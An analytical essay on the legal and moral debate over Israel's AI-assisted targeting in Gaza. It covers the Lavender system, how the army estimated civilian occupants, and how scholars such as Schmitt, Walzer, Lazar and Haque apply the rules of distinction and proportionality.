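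A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how large the error in counting civilians could be. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, and dozens of relatives had since moved in. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 died. According to the newspaper's reconstruction, the formula would have estimated only a handful of occupants because the neighbourhood had largely emptied. The army's actual estimate is not public. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel, so the case is evidence about how it counted civilians, not about the allowance for a junior operative.

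The method has another bias when the army tracks a person to his home. Suppose each house in a neighbourhood had ten residents besides the possible target, and half the families have left. The model assigns five people to every house, which is right on average. But when an alert shows that the target has come home, his family has probably stayed, and the true number is nearer ten. An allowance of five would still permit the strike.

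### The dispute over "statistical proportionality"

Just Security calls this method "statistical proportionality" and argues that Israel's use of it breached the duty to take feasible precautions. It first argues that the army failed to gather intelligence it could have obtained. Gaza is about 25 miles long, drones watched it around the clock, and the article maintains that the IDF could surveil any building there within minutes. After the 2002 assassination of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade killed 14 bystanders, an Israeli commission had already stressed the need for positive intelligence about civilians near a target.

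The second complaint is that the army ignored signs that the model was failing. According to the Times, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts from November 2023 that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Just Security proposes that armies combine statistical estimates with surveillance and correct them after each strike. It cites the Allied statisticians in the Second World War who used serial numbers to estimate German tank production far more accurately than spies did.

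The IDF defended its estimates in a January 2025 statement. It described the reliance on evacuation rates as "occasional", whereas the Times's sources called it routine. It said its methods had "high accuracy rates" and that nobody could expect a fail-safe assessment during intense fighting. It said that, where feasible, it also watched targets visually and timed strikes to reduce harm. It argued that a commander has to judge proportionality on the information reasonably available to him at the time. In October 2026, as Ben Kimon reported, it added that its directives do not let officers disregard civilians who stay behind after an evacuation warning.

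The IDF is right that a commander does not break the law merely because an honest estimate proves wrong. That defence is weaker for a method the army kept using after repeated warnings, especially against a man at home whom it could have struck later or not at all. The IDF's claim of high accuracy is also hard to assess because it gave no figures. To measure accuracy, the army would have to compare its estimates with the number of people its strikes killed, but 11 officers involved in selecting targets told the Times that the army rarely tried to count the dead in its reviews.

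## How do lawyers and ethicists separate a wrong target from excessive harm?

Lawyers first ask whether the army may attack a suspected militant at all, which is a question of distinction. If it may, they ask whether the strike would kill too many other people for the advantage it brings, which is a question of proportionality. Precautions are relevant to both questions.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, applied these rules to Lavender in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He considers Lavender directly relevant to distinction because it gathers information about who is a militant, but says it does not estimate civilian harm for the proportionality assessment. He accepts the IDF's description of Lavender as a database that analysts consult, and acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of how they use it.

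### Four strikes

In a hypothetical case, the army strikes four men whom analysts believe to be junior operatives, but two of them are civilians. One militant and one civilian are each alone on an empty road, while the other two men are at home, each with 15 relatives.

| The man | Bystanders | Rules at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Militant on the road | None | Distinction, which the strike satisfies |
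| Civilian on the road | None | Distinction, and the duty to verify |
| Militant at home | 15 | Proportionality, and the duty to spare his family |
| Civilian at home | 15 | All of these |

The two houses look the same to the commander. If his staff checked the civilian's identity carefully, mistaking him for an operative may be excusable. But the commander also accepted 15 other deaths. If 15 is too many for a junior operative, the strike would have been unlawful even if the man had been one. A reasonable mistake about the target is therefore no defence to a charge of excessive harm.

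A perfect classifier would prevent both strikes on civilians. At the militant's house, somebody would still have to decide whether killing him justified killing 15 of his relatives.

Armies also separate choosing targets from assessing harm to others, though not always cleanly. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, criticised the IDF's targeting in an article for Opinio Juris. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that estimates of civilian harm had no place in a discussion of Lavender, because armies select targets first and assess the harm to others separately. Elliott agreed about Lavender but pointed to another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, which two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, had described as merging the development of targets with the analysis of which weapons to use. Elliott wants a firewall between the staff who find targets and the staff who strike them.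 Cox thinks this would endanger civilians, because the two groups do better work together. However armies organise their staff, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive remain separate legal questions.

### Honest mistakes and the duty to check

Mistakenly attacking the wrong target does not by itself violate the rule of distinction. Schmitt describes the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful. This standard does not excuse carelessness, because attackers must verify their targets and, under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about his status. States disagree about how much doubt is needed for this presumption to apply. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

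No treaty sets a required percentage of certainty, so the law does not settle whether 90 percent is enough. The 90 percent that Abraham's sources reported was also an average for a list, while the duty to verify applies to the particular person the army is about to attack.

How much checking is feasible depends on the situation. Schmitt writes that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight takes far more effort. A man at home with his family at night is such a case. Schmitt nevertheless finds the criticism of the 20-second checks somewhat detached from context, because a professional army reviews a target in several steps. That is a fair answer if the later steps tested the man's identity, but Abraham's sources said that for junior operatives the only check was whether the target was male.

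Schmitt and the critics are closer on the law than they look, and disagree mostly about whether Israeli forces scrutinized the systems' output enough before acting on it. Schmitt argues that such systems can reduce errors, and even that failing to use them could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. But he calls reports of analysts accepting the output without further assessment "especially troubling". Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* goes further and concludes that if Israeli forces acted on these tools without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result, they violated the laws of war.

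Lawyers also disagree about the more basic question of what analysts have to verify. Schmitt counts members of organised armed groups as lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance limits this to members whose continuing function is to fight, so a cook or an accountant who never fights remains a civilian. Under that guidance, an analyst could correctly identify a man as a member of Hamas's armed wing, yet the army might still not be allowed to kill him. A. said that officers could bomb anyone who had worn the uniform in the past year or two. This fits Schmitt's broader test much better, but even under that test, it doesn't establish whether the man had since quit.

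### Judging commanders by what they expected

Proportionality also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. In the Lieber Institute's *Parsing Proportionality*, Schmitt quotes the test that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A strike that kills 40 people may therefore be lawful if its planners had good reason to expect two deaths, while planners who expected 40 deaths for a trivial gain may have acted unlawfully even if nobody died.

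To convict an individual of launching a disproportionate attack under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove that the attacker knew the attack would cause the harm and that the harm was "clearly excessive". An army can therefore break the proportionality rule without any of its officers committing that crime.

Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, stresses that civilian deaths alone do not establish a violation, since legal duties depend on the information and resources available at the time. He worries that outside reviewers increasingly judge military conduct by different standards from those commanders apply in battle. Nasu and Schmitt both work at West Point, and there is a wider argument about how much American military lawyers defer to commanders. Modirzadeh, in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, describes a movement among some of these lawyers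 to favour speed and commanders' discretion over outside scrutiny as they prepare for war with an adversary such as China. She argues that this outlook helps explain why the United States was reluctant to identify a single Israeli violation in Gaza. The rule about prior expectations is still orthodox law, but these concerns are a reason to ask who decides whether an expectation was reasonable, especially when the army keeps its estimates secret.

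### Can one number fit a whole class of targets?

Critics object that allowing up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior operative replaces the judgement the law requires for each strike, because the limit doesn't account for the military advantage of that strike.

The pace of the bombing adds to the worry. Elliott calculated from the air force's own announcements that the army was nominating about 36 targets an hour over the first 100 hours of the campaign. He estimated, generously in his view, that ten military lawyers were available at any one time, which would have left less than 17 minutes of one lawyer's time to review each target. Some of the targets were probably known Hamas sites that the army had validated earlier, and most of this happened before it adopted Lavender's lists wholesale. Cox is right that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, but without a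 lawyer the commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage himself, at the same speed.

Schmitt defends Lavender against much of the criticism, but his view of how much advantage an army gains by killing one junior operative helps the critics. He writes that killing the commander of a major unit could justify significant civilian harm, whereas killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify no civilian deaths at all. A low-ranking fighter asleep in a family flat is close to the second example. However, Gaza is small, and the same man might have been firing rockets or ambushing troops the next day.

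Defenders say an outsider cannot judge a target's value without knowing the military situation. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), which is not about Lavender, describes what American commanders consider. An enemy tank on a hilltop beside occupied houses may be worth destroying, despite the civilians in the houses, if it is holding up a battalion's advance. If the same tank is slowly approaching troops already spread out in defensive positions around a town, destroying it brings less advantage, and the same number of civilian deaths may be excessive. Senior leaders usually count for more because their deaths can affect a whole campaign.

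Because the value of even one tank changes so much with the circumstances, there is good reason not to call a strike disproportionate from its death toll alone, and equally good reason to distrust a fixed limit on civilian deaths. A single figure is unlikely to suit thousands of men who differed in role, location and what they were about to do. If officers treat a limit of 20 as permission, it is safe only if 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive even for the least important operative on the list. If the number is an approval threshold, which is how the IDF describes its limits, it could be lawful, provided that commanders still weighed civilian harm against military advantage for strikes below it.

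The defenders also argue that a commander may look beyond the single strike when assessing military advantage. Under the US military's law of war manual, commanders may consider advantage "in the full context of the war strategy". Israel's stated aim was to dismantle Hamas, which meant killing or capturing its ordinary fighters as well as its leaders. On this view, a junior operative matters because he is one of the many fighters Israel had to kill or capture to achieve that aim.

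That argument requires counting advantage and harm consistently. If killing 1,000 junior operatives would break a brigade, each death contributes about a thousandth of that result, and a commander may credit a strike that kills one operative with only that share. If he counts the whole result as the advantage, he should also count all the civilian harm, which could reach 20,000 deaths if every strike used the full allowance. Schmitt insists that only the harm from a particular attack counts, although one attack may consist of several strikes. An army must then measure the advantage over the same strikes as the harm.

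### What ethicists say about risk and doubt

Moral philosophers often use the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, to separate the target from the bystanders. It allows an act with a harmful side effect if the agent intends only the good result, does not use the harm as a means to that result, and has a weighty enough reason. An officer who bombs a militant's house intends to kill the militant and merely foresees that the family will die.

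Michael Walzer, the American political theorist, thought this demanded too little of soldiers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that soldiers must try to reduce the danger to civilians, not just refrain from wanting them dead. They must accept some risk to themselves in doing so, up to roughly the point where more risk would doom the operation. By this standard, an officer has to consider waiting until the man leaves home or sending troops to capture him.

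Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the IDF's code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israeli military intelligence, took the contrary view in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005). They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform and that his state needs a compelling reason to put his life at risk. They ranked the safety of soldiers above that of local civilians where the state does not effectively control the territory, but still wanted the army to minimize harm to those civilians. Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that an army should fight among enemy civilians as carefully as it would among its own.

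This disagreement has limited bearing on the reported strikes, because Kasher and Yadlin's ranking applies when sparing civilians would get soldiers killed. Abraham's sources said the army chose unguided bombs to save munitions, not to protect soldiers. Waiting for a man to go outside need not have put any soldier at risk either. The IDF could reply that a fighter who survives may kill soldiers once they enter Gaza. That would make soldiers' safety relevant, but only through a prediction about what one man would do later.

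Seth Lazar and Adil Haque deal more directly with doubt. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the evidence available, that the person was innocent. Other things being equal, killing a child whom planners knew to be in the house is worse than killing a civilian who had seemed 90 percent likely to be a militant. Intent complicates the comparison, because the officer intended to kill the man but not the child. Lowering Lavender's rating threshold produces more mistaken killings, and by Lazar's principle each added one is worse, because the evidence against that person was weaker.

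Haque, a legal scholar, is stricter about identity. In *Law and Morality at War* (2017) he argues that soldiers should presume a person to be a civilian unless they have decisive reason to believe otherwise. His test for harm to bystanders is more definite than the legal one: the harm is proportionate only if the attack prevents enemy forces from inflicting greater harm, in current or later operations, on the attacker's troops or on civilians. To justify killing 15 bystanders along with one junior operative, an army would have to expect that he would otherwise contribute to something worse than those 15 deaths. An attack on a man preparing another raid on Israel might meet that test, but it is hard to believe that attacks on every person on a list of thousands would.

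The law does not clearly require commanders to discount a target's value when they are unsure who he is. The Lieber Institute's article on military advantage explains that the advantage cannot be speculative, but that American doctrine lets commanders act in doubtful cases if they decide in good faith. Lazar's and Haque's arguments give a moral reason for such a discount, particularly when acting despite the doubt would kill a house full of people.

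### Objections to judging each strike alone

International law researcher Taylor Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak (2026) locate the violation in Lavender's design, before anyone makes a decision about a particular man and a particular house. In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rehak describes Lavender as using positive-unlabelled learning, a method that starts from a small group of confirmed militants and treats everyone else as unknown. The program therefore has no group of confirmed civilians to learn from. Woodcock says that everyone who scores above the chosen threshold becomes a target.

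If that is how the army used the scores, whoever set the threshold accepted in advance that some of the targets would be civilians. Asking only whether an individual officer made a reasonable mistake would overlook that earlier decision. An army that has measured a 10 percent error rate can foresee that it will kill some people by mistake. But human analysts also make predictable errors, and the law tolerates errors that feasible checks would not have caught. The design itself would be unlawful only if a score alone was enough to make someone a target, which Schmitt and the IDF deny. If they are right, any violation would have to be in how people checked the names.

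Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) objects to examining strikes one by one. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* retells an exchange published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, who then led the military, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

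Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions, while the strikes together killed on an enormous scale, which he calls genocide. He adds that as Israeli bombs became more accurate in the past, more people who were not the intended targets died, because precision became an argument for using force more often. The figure of 15,000 covers targets of every kind, so it does not show how much of the growth came from Lavender. But his point about precision also applies to the perfect classifier, which could raise civilian deaths by supplying a longer list of genuine militants, even though it never picked a wrong target.

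In its first reply to *NAZA*, the IDF dismissed as an absurd contradiction the claim that unintended harm from lawful attacks was deliberate or part of a genocide. The reply relies on the rules on targeting, which set no limit on the number of lawful strikes. Schmitt confirms that current law gives no basis for adding up civilian deaths across a campaign and comparing the total with the campaign's strategic advantage. He says the separate proportionality rule for self-defence, which limits how much force a state may use, doesn't directly limit civilian harm either. The pattern of a whole campaign does matter under the law on genocide and crimes against humanity, but a death toll alone proves neither crime. A prosecutor would have to prove genocidal intent for genocide, or an attack directed against the civilian population for crimes against humanity.

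The IDF's answer therefore rebuts the claim that the total alone makes the strikes disproportionate. But it works only if each strike was lawful, and the officers' testimony casts doubt on that. The total also matters as evidence about the individual strikes, because Schmitt allows that an attack's consequences can show what its planners believed or should have believed.
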